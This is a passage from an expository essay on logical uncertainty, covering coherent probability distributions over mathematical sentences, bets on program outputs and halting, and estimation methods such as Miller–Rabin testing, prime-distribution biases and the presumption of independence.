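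Nobody can run this procedure as described, because no general method exists for checking whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation builds one random collection after another, and spends a little longer looking for contradictions each time. When it finds a contradiction, it removes the latest sentence. It stops each collection once it contains either the sentence of interest or its negation, and records which. The proportion of collections containing the sentence approaches the sentence's true probability, because the search eventually finds any given contradiction.

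Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extend the theory to higher-order logic, whose sentences can be about functions and properties as well as individual objects. Their possible cases are interpretations, which give every symbol a meaning and so make every sentence true or false. They also want an agent to learn general laws from instances, which not every coherent distribution allows. Suppose an agent thinks each raven independently has a one-half chance of being black. After seeing a million black ravens, it still has credence one half that the next one is black and credence 0 that all ravens are black.

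They avoid this with two further conditions. One is a condition of Gaifman's, by which the probability of a general law is the limit of the probabilities that its first n instances all hold:

$$P(\forall x\,\varphi(x)) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P\big(\varphi(0)\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi(n)\big).$$

The other is that every sentence that is true in some suitable interpretation must have a probability above 0. An interpretation is suitable if any two nameable functions that differ also differ on some object with a name. A law implies its instances, so the law's probability after n confirmed instances is P(law)/P(first n instances). The denominator tends to P(law) as n grows, by Gaifman's condition, and P(law) isn't 0, so the ratio tends to 1.

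To show that such a distribution exists, Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have a suitable interpretation and choose one interpretation for each. The i-th interpretation gets a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights are ½, ⅙, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. Each sentence's probability is at least the weight of its own interpretation, so no sentence on the list has a probability of 0. But no program can draw up the list, and Hutter and colleagues leave open how an agent should approximate the distribution. In Demski's distribution, a general law's probability doesn't always rise to 1 as its instances accumulate, which Demski mentions as a weakness.

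### Why halting computations leave no room for doubt

If a program p halts and prints 3, every coherent distribution over the sentences of Peano arithmetic must assign probability 1 to the sentence that states this, as the following argument shows.

1. The run of p has finitely many steps, and each step makes a small change to a finite string of symbols. Numbers can serve as codes for these strings, so a sentence of arithmetic can describe the whole run.
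2. Checking one step amounts to a calculation with particular whole numbers, and Peano arithmetic has a proof of the result of every such calculation.
3. Together, these short proofs make a proof of "p prints 3". Since p can't print two different answers, there is also a proof of "p doesn't print 7".
4. A coherent distribution gives every theorem a probability of 1. So "p prints 3" has a probability of 1, and "p prints 7" has a probability of 0.

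The length of the run makes no difference, because the conditions for coherence don't depend on the length of proofs. The trillionth prime ends in 3 in every complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, so no choice of weights can produce the robot's credence of one in four. If the robot took its prices from a coherent distribution, it would pay up to $1 for the ticket on 3 before doing any calculation.

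It could not compute those prices, though, because no computable distribution is coherent, as Garrabrant and colleagues note. Suppose a program could estimate the probability of any sentence to within 0.1. Then a second program, d, could run it on the sentence "d prints 1" and print 0 if the estimate is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text.) If d prints 1, then "d prints 1" is a theorem and has probability 1, so the estimate was at least 0.9 and d would have printed 0. If d prints 0, the estimate was at most 0.1 and d would have printed 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the estimating program can't exist.

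Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent distribution as the final state of a reasoner who could think forever, has proved everything provable, and can be uncertain only about independent sentences. For example, a coherent distribution may give a probability of 0.7 to "the contradiction search never halts", because some extensions contain that sentence and others contain its negation. An agent with these credences would be certain about digits of pi, on which a bet could pay out next week, but might be unsure whether arithmetic is consistent.

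Gaifman's condition removes even that uncertainty. If the contradiction search never halts, then for every number n, a finite check proves that it hasn't halted by step n. Each sentence "it hasn't halted by step n" therefore has probability 1, so the limit is 1, and the condition gives "it never halts" probability 1. The same is true for every other program that never halts. So if the Peano axioms have probability 1, the condition that lets an agent learn about ravens from experience also requires it to know in advance which programs halt.

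### Approximations that become coherent

The agent could instead start with incoherent probabilities and improve them. At stage n, an approximating program gives φ a probability M<sub>n</sub>(φ). Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it is too weak to require only that these probabilities tend to a coherent distribution as n grows. A program could meet that requirement and still be no help to anyone who had to bet early, because it could give "the trillionth prime ends in 2" a probability of 0.99 until it had finished finding the prime, then change it to 0.

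They therefore require more of the early stages, in a condition they call inductive coherence. It applies to sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly, meaning that it produces the n-th sentence in polynomial time, however long a proof of that sentence would be. An approximation is inductively coherent if:

1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If each sentence in such a sequence provably implies the next, then M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) settles down to some limit.
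3. If three such sequences provably contain exactly one true sentence at each position n, the sum of the three probabilities at stage n tends to 1.

The sentences change as n grows, so the program can't satisfy the third condition by waiting until it has settled each question. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the condition extends from three sequences to any fixed number. One example is the ten claims that the 10<sup>n</sup>th digit of pi is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Anyone can write these down quickly for a given n, and exactly one is true, so the sum of their probabilities at stage n must approach 1 as n grows. This is a gradual version of the rule that the agent's ten prices must add up.

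The program's probabilities must also reflect patterns in what is provable. If a fast program can list an endless series of theorems, such as "the 10<sup>n</sup>th prime is odd", the probability of the nth theorem at stage n must tend to 1. If two sentences are provably equivalent at each n, their probabilities must tend to agree, even if the proofs grow faster than any exponential function. A single sentence repeated forever counts as a sequence that a program can write quickly, so an inductively coherent approximation also becomes coherent in the limit.

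They modify Demski's procedure to construct an approximation that meets these conditions. The modified procedure draws random programs instead of random sentences, treats each program's output as a list of claims, and adds the whole list if a limited search finds no contradiction. At stage n it uses 2<sup>n</sup> random strings of 2<sup>n</sup> bits each. At stage 10 that is 1,048,576 random bits, so computing the probabilities exactly by brute force would mean checking 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> cases.

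Inductive coherence also doesn't tell the agent which odds to offer. A program that gave 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the others, at every stage, would satisfy the rule about the sum. Garrabrant and colleagues think a reasonable estimator should give a probability of 10% to the claim that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is a 7, and they concede that nothing in their condition leads one to expect it. Another paper from the same year, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, deals with learning such frequencies, but at the time nobody knew how to combine the two results. (Logical induction was a later attempt to meet both demands.)

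### Probabilities for outputs

In the computation approach, the possible cases are a program's outputs, plus "no output" if the program might run forever. A program that prints a single digit if it halts has eleven cases, and their credences add up to 1.

These credences change as the agent runs more of the program. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.6 that the program will halt within 1,000 steps, 0.1 that it will halt later, and 0.3 that it will never halt. It runs 1,000 steps and the program is still going. The first possibility is gone, so the credence in "no output" should rise to

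$$\frac{0.3}{0.1 + 0.3} = 0.75.$$

If the program keeps running, this credence will continue to rise, but it won't reach 1 as long as the agent gives any credence to the program's halting later. A coherent distribution over sentences would not change at all during a run that halts, because it would already have been certain of every step. (Where the agent might get its starting figures from is a separate question.)

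One argument for this approach, made in online discussions of logical uncertainty, draws on the way some programming languages delay evaluating expressions. A program can store "the sum of the first million primes" without evaluating it, or evaluate just enough of a long list to find its first item. The agent can spread its credence over the possible values of an unevaluated expression and narrow that spread as the evaluation proceeds, eliminating doubt only when the expression is fully evaluated. On this view, an agent uncertain about a digit of pi knows that there is a digit but not which one it is, and this uncertainty has little to do with whether some sentence is true.

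Another argument from the same discussions is that an agent may meet programs that run forever, though nobody can prove that they do. The agent must still decide how long to wait for output, and its credence in "no output" can guide that decision without a proof. Defenders of the approach add that computations include proof systems as a special case, because a program can search for proofs.

Critics reply that credences that ignore logical consequences no longer obey the product rule,

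$$P(A \wedge B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

If an agent is certain of A, and certain of B given A, the rules of probability make it certain of B. So if the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1 and imply that a digit is 7, the only correct credence that the digit is 7 is 1. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe logical uncertainty as a departure from standard probability theory.

Within a single computation, however, the product rule works. If the agent gives each digit a credence of 0.1, its credence that the digit is odd is 0.5, and its credence that the digit is above 5 given that it is odd is 0.4, because 7 and 9 are two of the five odd digits. The product is 0.2, which is its credence that the digit is 7 or 9. The critics get a contradiction only by adding that P(7 | axioms) must be 1 because the axioms imply that the digit is 7. An agent that hasn't found the implication can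 assign 0.1 instead. With P(axioms) = 1, the product is 0.1, as the rule requires. The agent has given up the requirement that its conditional credences match every implication.

The critics have a stronger case when there are several programs. Suppose one program prints a distant digit of pi and another prints 9 minus the same digit. An agent that only has separate credences for each program's output can't use the result of one to predict the other. It needs credences for the hundred pairs of outputs, and has to recognize that ninety of them are impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues give examples of claims that compare programs, such as that one computation will use less memory than another. Such claims are natural to express in logic, which is the main reason they study computations through sentences.

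### When does the bet pay?

The argument that the ten prices must add up to 1 relied on exactly one ticket paying. For a digit of pi, the two sides can settle the bet by running a program that they know will halt. If the program might never halt, they need an eleventh ticket for "no output", but it may never be possible to confirm that this ticket has won.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) describes how to bet on a claim that people can refute but not confirm, such as "Bob is immortal". The ticket pays $1 immediately, and the holder must return it if Bob dies. A ticket on "this program never halts" can work the same way.

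With this arrangement, the argument that the probabilities must add up to 1 still works. Suppose the agent buys all eleven tickets for $1.20 in total. The opponent immediately pays the agent $1 on the "no output" ticket. If the program later prints 7, the agent returns that dollar and the opponent pays $1 on the ticket for 7. The agent is therefore down 20 cents from the first day onwards, whether or not the program ever halts. This assumes that neither side cares about interest and that the agent can always repay the dollar.

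The returnable dollar also works for the contradiction search, even though the sentence is independent, because the bet depends on what the program does and not on a proof. If tickets pay only when somebody finds a proof, neither the ticket on an independent sentence nor the ticket on its negation will ever pay, so both are worth nothing and their fair prices add up to 0. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that real prediction markets on open questions often have this fault, because traders predict whether someone will prove a claim rather than whether it is true.

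MacFie avoids these complications by considering only problems that an algorithm can decide. He illustrates what can go wrong with a claim that Gödel used: for every n, there is at least one digit other than 0 between the n-th and n²-th decimals of pi. Gödel thought that the claim's probability tends to 1 as people check larger values of n. George Boolos asked how anyone would compute such a probability, and at what n it would pass 0.999. MacFie points out that the claim may have neither a proof nor a refutation. A bet on it using a returnable dollar would still have a defined outcome, since a long enough run of zeros would refute the claim. But MacFie wants to score methods of estimation against the right answers, so he needs problems whose answers can eventually be computed.

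He compares methods over many inputs because, for a single question with a fixed answer, the best method is whichever happens to have the right answer written into it. This suits the computation approach well, since a program and its possible inputs already form a class of questions.

Some claims, such as "p halts on every input", are harder to bet on than "this program never halts". Seeing p halt on a million inputs doesn't confirm the claim, nor is it refuted if p is still running on some input. A market can't solve this by letting people exchange their ticket each day for one on a limited version of the claim, which covers only the numbers up to that day's number. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why with the claim that some number is at least as large as every number. The claim is false, but the ticket would look like a winner every day, because the limited version is always true. On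 day 100, for example, 100 is at least as large as every number up to 100.

They prove that no other formula would work either. Suppose a program sets the daily value of every ticket, and the value always tends to $1 for true sentences and to $0 for false ones. "The value tends to $1" is itself a sentence of arithmetic with three alternating quantifiers (for every margin of error there is a day such that on every later day the value is within that margin of $1). Every sentence would then be equivalent to one with only three, but some sentences with four are known not to be. The same argument rules out a logarithmic scoring rule for such sentences.

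Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose that people bet instead on a game they adapt from Jaakko Hintikka. A Verifier tries to show that the sentence is true, and a Falsifier tries to show that it is false. The Verifier chooses any finite set of numbers for each "there is", and the Falsifier does the same for each "for every". When no quantifiers are left, somebody does the remaining calculation and the winner gets $1. The price of a sentence is what people will pay to play as Verifier.

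In the game for the claim "p halts on every input", the Falsifier names an input and the Verifier then names a number of steps. They run p on that input, and the Verifier wins if p halts within that many steps. If the claim is true, the Verifier can always win by running p on the input before answering and naming the number of steps it took to halt. If the claim is false, the Falsifier can win by naming an input on which p runs forever. A bet on the claim can therefore be settled in a finite number of steps, even though no run of p could settle the claim itself.

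In the theoretical market, a sentence's price tends to $1 if some program can play as Verifier and beat every program that plays as Falsifier, and to $0 if the reverse is true. But for some true sentences no program can do this. One example is "for every program there is a number of steps by which it has halted, if it ever halts", which is obviously true. To win, the Verifier has to name a large enough number for whatever program the Falsifier picks. A program that could always do so would solve the halting problem, because anyone could run the Falsifier's program for that many steps and, if it hadn't halted by then, conclude that it never will.

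A trader may therefore be certain that a sentence is true and still refuse to pay close to $1 for it, because she doesn't expect to win the game. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their market lacks the usual incentive for traders to bid the price up to their credence. They prove that every price eventually settles, but can't say at what value when neither side has a winning program. This limits the wagers argument, because a betting quotient for a simple computation measures a credence in its output, but for more complicated sentences it partly measures how well someone can play the game.

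### Translating between the two approaches

"Program p prints 3" is a sentence, so anyone who assigns probabilities to sentences can also assign them to p's outputs. If p provably has only finitely many possible outputs, then under a coherent distribution the probabilities of those outputs and of "p never halts" add up to 1.

When a program has infinitely many possible outputs, their probabilities can add up to less than the probability that it halts. The contradiction search prints the number of the first proof of "0 = 1" that it finds. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove for each particular number that the search doesn't print it, because checking one proof is a finite task. Every output therefore has a probability of 0, yet a coherent distribution may still give a probability of 0.3 to the search halting and printing some number. Gaifman's condition rules this out, but only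 by making the agent certain that the search never halts.

Translating sentences into computations also loses information. For any sentence, one can write a program that searches for a proof and a refutation at the same time, and prints 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a refutation. The agent's credences in 1, 0 and "no output" are then its credences that the sentence is provable, refutable or independent. They leave out how likely the sentence is to be true if it is independent, and a coherent distribution can be uncertain only about the truth of independent sentences.

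The two approaches therefore don't differ because one uses programs and the other uses sentences. The difference lies in which logical relations the agent's credences have to respect before it has discovered them:

| | Credences in outputs | Coherent distribution over sentences | Inductively coherent approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillionth prime ends in 3, before computing it | One in four is allowed | Must be 1 | Any value at a given stage, 1 in the limit |
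| Contradiction search never halts | Rises as the search runs on | Any value, or 1 with Gaifman's condition | Settles on some value |
| Relations between programs | Those the agent has noticed | All that are provable | Some patterns early, all provable relations in the limit |
| Can a program compute it? | Yes | No | Yes, but very slowly |

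## How can an agent reach odds for one particular computation?

Coherence requires an agent's ten prices for a digit to add up to 1, but it allows almost any prices that do. To choose among them, the agent needs some information about the computation, or a sensible way to choose without any. Some methods of getting odds take no calculation and others take a lot, and they don't always give the same odds.

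### Treating the answers alike

An agent with no information favouring one answer over another can give every answer the same probability, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Under this principle, each possible value of the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of pi has a probability of one in ten. As MacFie notes, someone who has learned only that the digit is odd would naturally give one in five to each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

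For a single digit, these odds don't depend on the unproved claim that the ten digits are equally common in pi. Suppose that, far out in the expansion, one digit fills 19% of the places and the other nine fill 9% each, but the agent has no idea which digit is the common one. Its credence that a distant digit is a 7 is still

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times 0.19 + \tfrac{9}{10}\times 0.09 = 0.10.$$

The claim matters more for bets on several digits. If the digits were uneven in this way but otherwise unrelated, two distant digits would match 10.9% of the time instead of 10%. An agent that gives this possibility some probability should pay slightly more than 10 cents for a ticket on a match.

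A bigger difficulty is that the odds depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. The question "Is 10<sup>100</sup> + 267 prime?" has two possible answers, and treating them as equally likely gives each a probability of one half. But an agent that repeatedly paid 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a number this large is prime would win about once in 230 tries.

### Adding a few theorems

The robot in *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* combines this kind of symmetry with whatever it has time to prove. It deduces what it can, then chooses the probabilities with the greatest entropy that its theorems allow. Entropy measures how evenly an agent has spread its credence, and for probabilities p<sub>i</sub> it is

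$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

If the theorems only rule out cases, entropy is greatest when all the remaining cases have the same probability.

The post works through an example with three statements, A, B and C, of which exactly one is true. The robot doesn't know this at first, so it starts with all eight combinations of true and false, and A is true in four of them. It then proves one theorem at a time:

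| Latest theorem | Combinations left | Those with A true | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 4/8 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4 | 4/7 |
| A and B aren't both true | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| A and C aren't both true | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B and C aren't both true | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The first theorem removes the combination in which all three statements are false. Proving that A excludes B removes two combinations, one with C true and one with C false. Proving that A excludes C removes only one more, because the combination with all three true was already removed. The last theorem removes the combination in which B and C are true and A is false. This raises the probability of A even though A does not appear in the theorem, so the robot has to keep track of indirect connections between statements as well as direct ones.

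The post includes an exercise on whether proving another theorem can lower the probability of the right answer. The table shows that it can. If A is true, proving two theorems lowers its probability from 4/7 to 1/4.

The drop can be much worse with ten digits. Suppose the robot has proved that at least one digit is right and that 3 excludes each of the other nine, but has proved nothing about how those nine are related. Of the 512 combinations still possible, one has 3 as the answer and the rest have one or more of the other digits, so the probability of 3 is 1/512. The robot would sell a ticket on 3, the winning digit, for a fifth of a cent. The probability returns to one in ten once the robot has proved the remaining exclusions, and rises to one in four when it rules out the digits that a large prime can't end in.

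The post expresses the hope that the robot will give the correct answer a higher probability the longer it runs, but these examples show that this isn't guaranteed. The figure of 1/512 is also hard to defend as a fair reflection of ignorance, since it comes from the order in which the robot happened to do its proofs. A better robot would notice that it could prove the same things about the other digits, and would wait until it had treated them all alike before naming a price.

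The method also takes a lot of computation if the robot lists every combination, because each new statement doubles the number of combinations. Ten statements have 1,024 combinations and a hundred have about 10<sup>30</sup>. Theorems that only rule cases out also don't help with a question like whether 10<sup>100</sup> + 267 is prime. The robot's probability that it is prime stays at one half until the robot proves the answer or adds some information about how common primes are.

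### How common are primes of this size?

According to the prime number theorem, about one in every ln x whole numbers near a large number x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of 10<sup>100</sup> is about 230, so an agent that knows only the rough size of 10<sup>100</sup> + 267 can assign a probability of about 1/230 that it is prime.

A few seconds' work improves on this. The number ends in 7, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and its digits add up to 16, so 3 doesn't either. Of every 30 consecutive whole numbers, only 8 have none of these factors, and all the large primes are among those 8. The probability is therefore

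$$\frac{1}{230}\times\frac{30}{8} \approx \frac{1}{61}.$$

The agent should now pay about 1.6 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime, instead of about 0.4 cents. It can keep trying larger divisors, but they soon change the odds much less. Ruling out 2 doubles the probability, while ruling out 97 raises it by only about 1%. If no prime below 100 divides the number, the probability is about 1/28.

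The prime number theorem has been proved, unlike the even spread of pi's digits. But it describes how many primes there are in a long stretch of numbers. To apply it to the single number 10<sup>100</sup> + 267, the agent has to assume that this number is as likely to be prime as nearby numbers that have the same small factors ruled out. MacFie describes this as the same symmetry argument that gives one in ten for the digit of pi.

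### Random tests for primes

The Miller–Rabin test can tell the agent far more about this particular number, in a fraction of a second. Each round starts with a random whole number a from 1 to n − 1, where n is the number to test. If n leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 10<sup>100</sup> + 267 does, the agent only has to find the remainder when it divides

$$a^{(n-1)/2}$$

by n. (Other odd numbers may need a few extra checks.) If n is prime, the remainder is always 1 or n − 1, and the number passes. Any other remainder proves that n is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers. The power itself would be far too long to write down, but the agent can reach it by about 330 squarings and keep only the remainder each time.

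Some composite numbers pass by luck. One is 91, which is 7 × 13. If a is 2, the remainder is 57, which proves that 91 is composite, but if a is 10, the remainder is 90, so 91 passes. It passes for 18 of the 90 choices of a, or one in five. No odd composite number passes for more than a quarter of the choices.

Suppose that 10<sup>100</sup> + 267 passes ten rounds. A prime was certain to do so, whereas a composite number had a chance of at most 1 in 4<sup>10</sup>, which is about one in a million. The agent started with odds of 1 to 60 in favour of a prime, so by Bayes' rule its new odds are at least

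$$\frac{1}{60}\times 4^{10} \approx 17{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The credence that a number is composite after it passes the test depends on how common primes are among numbers of its kind, as well as on the test's error rate. Suppose we test 61 million such numbers. About one million are prime, and they all pass. Of the 60 million composites, at most about 57 pass. So about one in 17,000 of the numbers that pass could be composite, even though the test passes no more than one composite in a million. Someone who used the one-in-a-million figure as their credence would be overconfident by a factor of 60 if composites passed as often as the limit allows. Most composites pass much less often, so the odds that a passing number is prime are usually far better than 17,000 to 1.

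The calculation relies on the agent choosing <i>a</i> at random. If it always uses the same list of values, somebody can construct a composite number that passes for every value on the list. The main limitation is that most questions have no such test. Random sampling can help with some of them, as it did with the area of a square inside a circle, but nobody has found a quick test for a guess about the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi.

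### Clues from other primes

The robot has to bet on the last digit of the trillionth prime, so testing for primality won't help it. It knows that the digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, and mathematicians have proved that these four endings are equally common among primes in the long run. But consecutive primes have the same ending less often than they would if their endings were unrelated. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, counted the pairs of endings among the first hundred million primes. Only about 18% of these primes have the same last digit as the prime before, rather than 25%.

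Suppose someone tells the robot that the prime just before the trillionth ends in 1. The counts suggest the following odds for the next one:

| Next prime ends in | First 100 million primes | Primes up to 10<sup>12</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 29.7% | 28.8% |
| 7 | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| 9 | 21.8% | 22.8% |

The trillionth prime is about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, so the right-hand column is the better guide. With an $8 prize, the robot's guess was worth $2 before it heard about the neighbouring prime, and is now worth about $2.30. Without that hint, the robot has no reason to change its odds, because the biases that follow each of the four endings balance out.

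A robot that relied on the first hundred million primes would choose 7, because it is slightly ahead of 3 among them. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan found that 7 keeps this lead until the primes reach about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup>, after which 3 moves ahead and seems to stay there, as their conjecture predicts. The robot would therefore choose the less likely digit for the trillionth prime. This barely lowers its chance of being right, because the two digits are so close, but it could not discover the mistake from the first hundred million primes alone.

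An agent should trust a pattern further if it knows what causes it. Holt (2024), in *Expected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, attributes the bias to the gaps between primes. Two consecutive primes can have the same last digit only if the gap between them is a multiple of 10, and a few small gaps dominate among primes small enough to list. The most common is 6, which takes a prime ending in 1 to one ending in 7. Larger gaps, including 20 and 30, become common only very slowly as the numbers grow. Holt therefore expects the bias to fade eventually, but not within any feasible count. The share of repeated endings rises from 18.1% in the first hundred million primes to about 19.5% in the primes up to 10<sup>12</sup>, and under the conjecture it approaches 25% in the limit. So the robot can reasonably extrapolate the counts to the trillionth prime, but not to primes with a million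 digits.

### Will a silent program ever stop?

An agent waiting for a program's output may need odds on whether the program will halt. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Calude and Stay, begins with a machine that has eight possible programs, each three bits long. Two of them halt at the first step, four halt later, and two run forever. Someone who picks one at random should start with a credence of 6/8 that it will halt. If it is still running after five steps, six programs remain possible and four of them halt, so the credence falls to 2/3. After fifteen steps it is 1/3, and after sixteen it is 0, because the last program that halts has stopped by then.

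Nobody can make a list like this for programs of every length, because no program can compute how long the slowest halting program of each length will run. It is sometimes possible for short programs. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* describes running every program of up to 84 bits on one simple machine for up to 100 instructions, then proving that those still running would never halt. An agent that knows this result needs no odds for such a program after the hundredth instruction.

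For longer programs, Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over running times. They prove that for any k, one can then calculate a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2<sup>−k</sup> of halting later. The result depends heavily on the distribution. In one of their examples, the probability falls below one in a thousand after about ten steps plus a constant that depends on the machine. Unless that constant is very large, an agent that followed this rule would give up on almost every useful program.

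The agent also needs a starting credence that the program never halts. Suppose it thinks that a program of this kind that halts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of running past T. If the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the program never halts, and the program is still running at T, the agent's credence that it will halt falls to about 0.001. But if the agent starts with a credence of only 0.001 that the program never halts, because a careful engineer wrote it, the same evidence lowers its credence in halting only to about 0.5.

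Calude and Stay defend their approach by arguing that a program that has run for a very long time can halt only at one of a few special times. If a 20-bit program halts after t steps, then "run this program and count the steps" is a short description of t. There are only about a million 20-bit programs, but about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> numbers that are 100 bits long. Even allowing for a few extra bits to describe the counting, hardly any of those numbers can be the running time of a 20-bit program. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, prove the claim in a more general setting and show that the cut-off time can't be made much shorter.

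The argument makes late halting look less likely if the agent would otherwise have spread its credence evenly over times. But 2<sup>100</sup> is one of the special numbers because it has a very short description, and a programmer can easily write a loop that counts to 2<sup>100</sup> and stops. Halting times are rare among numbers, but it doesn't follow that few programs halt late.

A more promising approach is to base the distribution on the running times of actual programs, as Calude and Dumitrescu (2018) do in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*, but the choice of programs and machine still matters. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2005), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that a single algorithm can decide halting for almost all Turing machine programs. Their proof relies on the tape having an end, because most random programs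 soon run off it. The result therefore doesn't help someone waiting for a program that a person wrote for a purpose.

### The presumption of independence

Many computations combine several results, and an agent may have odds for each result but no idea how they are related. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a principle that mathematicians often use informally, and which Terence Tao had set out in 2012. Unless there is some reason to think that two claims are related, one should estimate

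$$P(A \wedge B) \approx P(A)\,P(B),$$

and revise the estimate if a connection comes to light.

One of their examples is whether SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits, outputs all zeros for at least one 256-bit input. There are 2<sup>256</sup> such inputs, too many to try. But if each has an independent 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of producing all zeros, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. An agent can therefore price a bet that pays $1 if such an input exists at about 63 cents, without running the function.

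Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, show how such an estimate can change. Multiplying 1/230 by 1/230 gives a probability of about 1 in 53,000 that a number x near 10<sup>100</sup> and x + 2 are both prime. But if x is prime, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, and there are smaller corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, to about 1 in 40,000. The numbers 10<sup>100</sup> + 267 and 10<sup>100</sup> + 269 can't be twin primes, because the digits of the second add up to 18, so it is divisible by 3.

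The same presumption fails for x and x + 1. It gives them a 1 in 53,000 chance of both being prime, yet one of them is always even. If an agent treats all such pairs as independent, it also concludes with probability 1 that infinitely many consecutive numbers are both prime, which is false. It gives the same probability to the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many twin primes, and most mathematicians believe that conjecture. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities allow for chance, but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. They are therefore unsafe as betting quotients. Before paying close to $1 for a ticket on the conjecture, an agent should estimate how likely it is to have missed something, and the presumption doesn't tell it how.

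The presumption can also give different answers to the same question. Christiano and colleagues use it to explain why about one number in ln x is prime. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p divides one number in p, so they multiply the factors (1 − 1/p) and solve for a density of primes that fits. But multiplying the factors for the actual primes below 10<sup>100</sup> gives about 1/410, by a theorem of Franz Mertens. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so it is just as reasonable to stop at 10<sup>50</sup>, which gives about 1/205. The correct figure is 1/230. Divisibility by different primes isn't quite independent, because a number can have only so many large factors.

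Christiano and colleagues want to turn the informal practice into a precise method, which they call a heuristic estimator. This program would take a claim and a set of arguments about it, and produce a best guess. They list several properties it should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all the properties on their list. Estimation is difficult even for small logic circuits. In one with three random input bits, treating every intermediate result as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1, but the true probability is 16/64. The estimate is wrong because two of the intermediate results share an input.

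An estimator doesn't have to get closer to the truth with every valid argument, because no estimator could. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the agent estimates their sum as 0. It then sees a proof that A is +1 and raises its estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. In the same way, the robot's true theorems lowered the probability of the right digit. An opponent who already knows the answer could exploit this by showing the agent only the proofs that mislead it.

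*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) continues this work under the name of deductive estimation. It observes that mathematicians have published many heuristic arguments, but few people have tried to formalize the rules behind them. Until somebody finds those rules, an agent has to judge for itself when two results are unrelated.

### Which class does the number belong to?

Most of these methods compare a computation with others like it, and there is usually more than one way to do so. The number 10<sup>100</sup> + 267 belongs to all of the following classes:

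| Class | Share that are prime |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers near 10<sup>100</sup> | 1 in 230 |
| Those that are odd | 1 in 115 |
| Those that end in 7 | 1 in 92 |
| Those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 1 in 61 |
| Those with no prime factor below 100 | 1 in 28 |

Philosophers call the choice among such classes the reference-class problem. A natural answer is to use the narrowest class whose share of primes one knows. The narrowest class of all contains only the number itself, and its share is 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it is not, so a bounded agent has to use the narrowest class it has had time to identify. This works well for the classes in the table, since an agent that has tried every divisor below 100 has better grounds for its odds than one that has only counted the digits.

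The advice is less useful when neither of two classes contains the other. Calude and Stay mention an estimate by Langdon and Poli that, on one machine, about 1/√N of the programs N bits long will halt, or about one in a hundred 10,000-bit programs. But most programs that people keep do halt. An agent that finds an unlabelled 10,000-bit program for that machine on an old disk can put it in either class. It needs to know what fraction of the programs that belong to both classes halt, and probably nobody has measured that.

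The agent may also wonder why it is facing this question. A number that appears as an example in a discussion of primes isn't a random number near 10<sup>100</sup>. Writers like to choose primes, or composites that look like primes, and nobody has measured how often they choose each. A suspicious reader would be right to put the odds that 10<sup>100</sup> + 267 is prime well above 1 in 61, because it is the smallest prime above 10<sup>100</sup>.

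Strong evidence can make the choice of class almost irrelevant. After ten passed rounds of Miller–Rabin, an agent that started from 1/230 has odds of at least about 4,600 to 1, and one that started from 1/28 has at least about 39,000 to 1. Two more rounds would raise either agent's odds by a larger factor than the one separating them. Even an agent that suspected a trick and started from one in a billion would have odds of over 1,000 to 1 after twenty rounds. But the robot can't run a test like this on the last digit of the trillionth prime, so its price still depends on the class it chooses.

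MacFie thinks this makes mathematical probabilities partly subjective, since people can reasonably disagree about which set of problems a question belongs to. He quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who complained that mathematics has "none of that uniformity" which makes induction reliable in other fields. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has imagined a paper from around the year 2100 that claims to show, with probability above 0.99999, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Two readers could agree on every calculation in that paper and still disagree about the probability because they place the conjecture in different sets of problems.

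## What makes odds good when nobody can check them in time?

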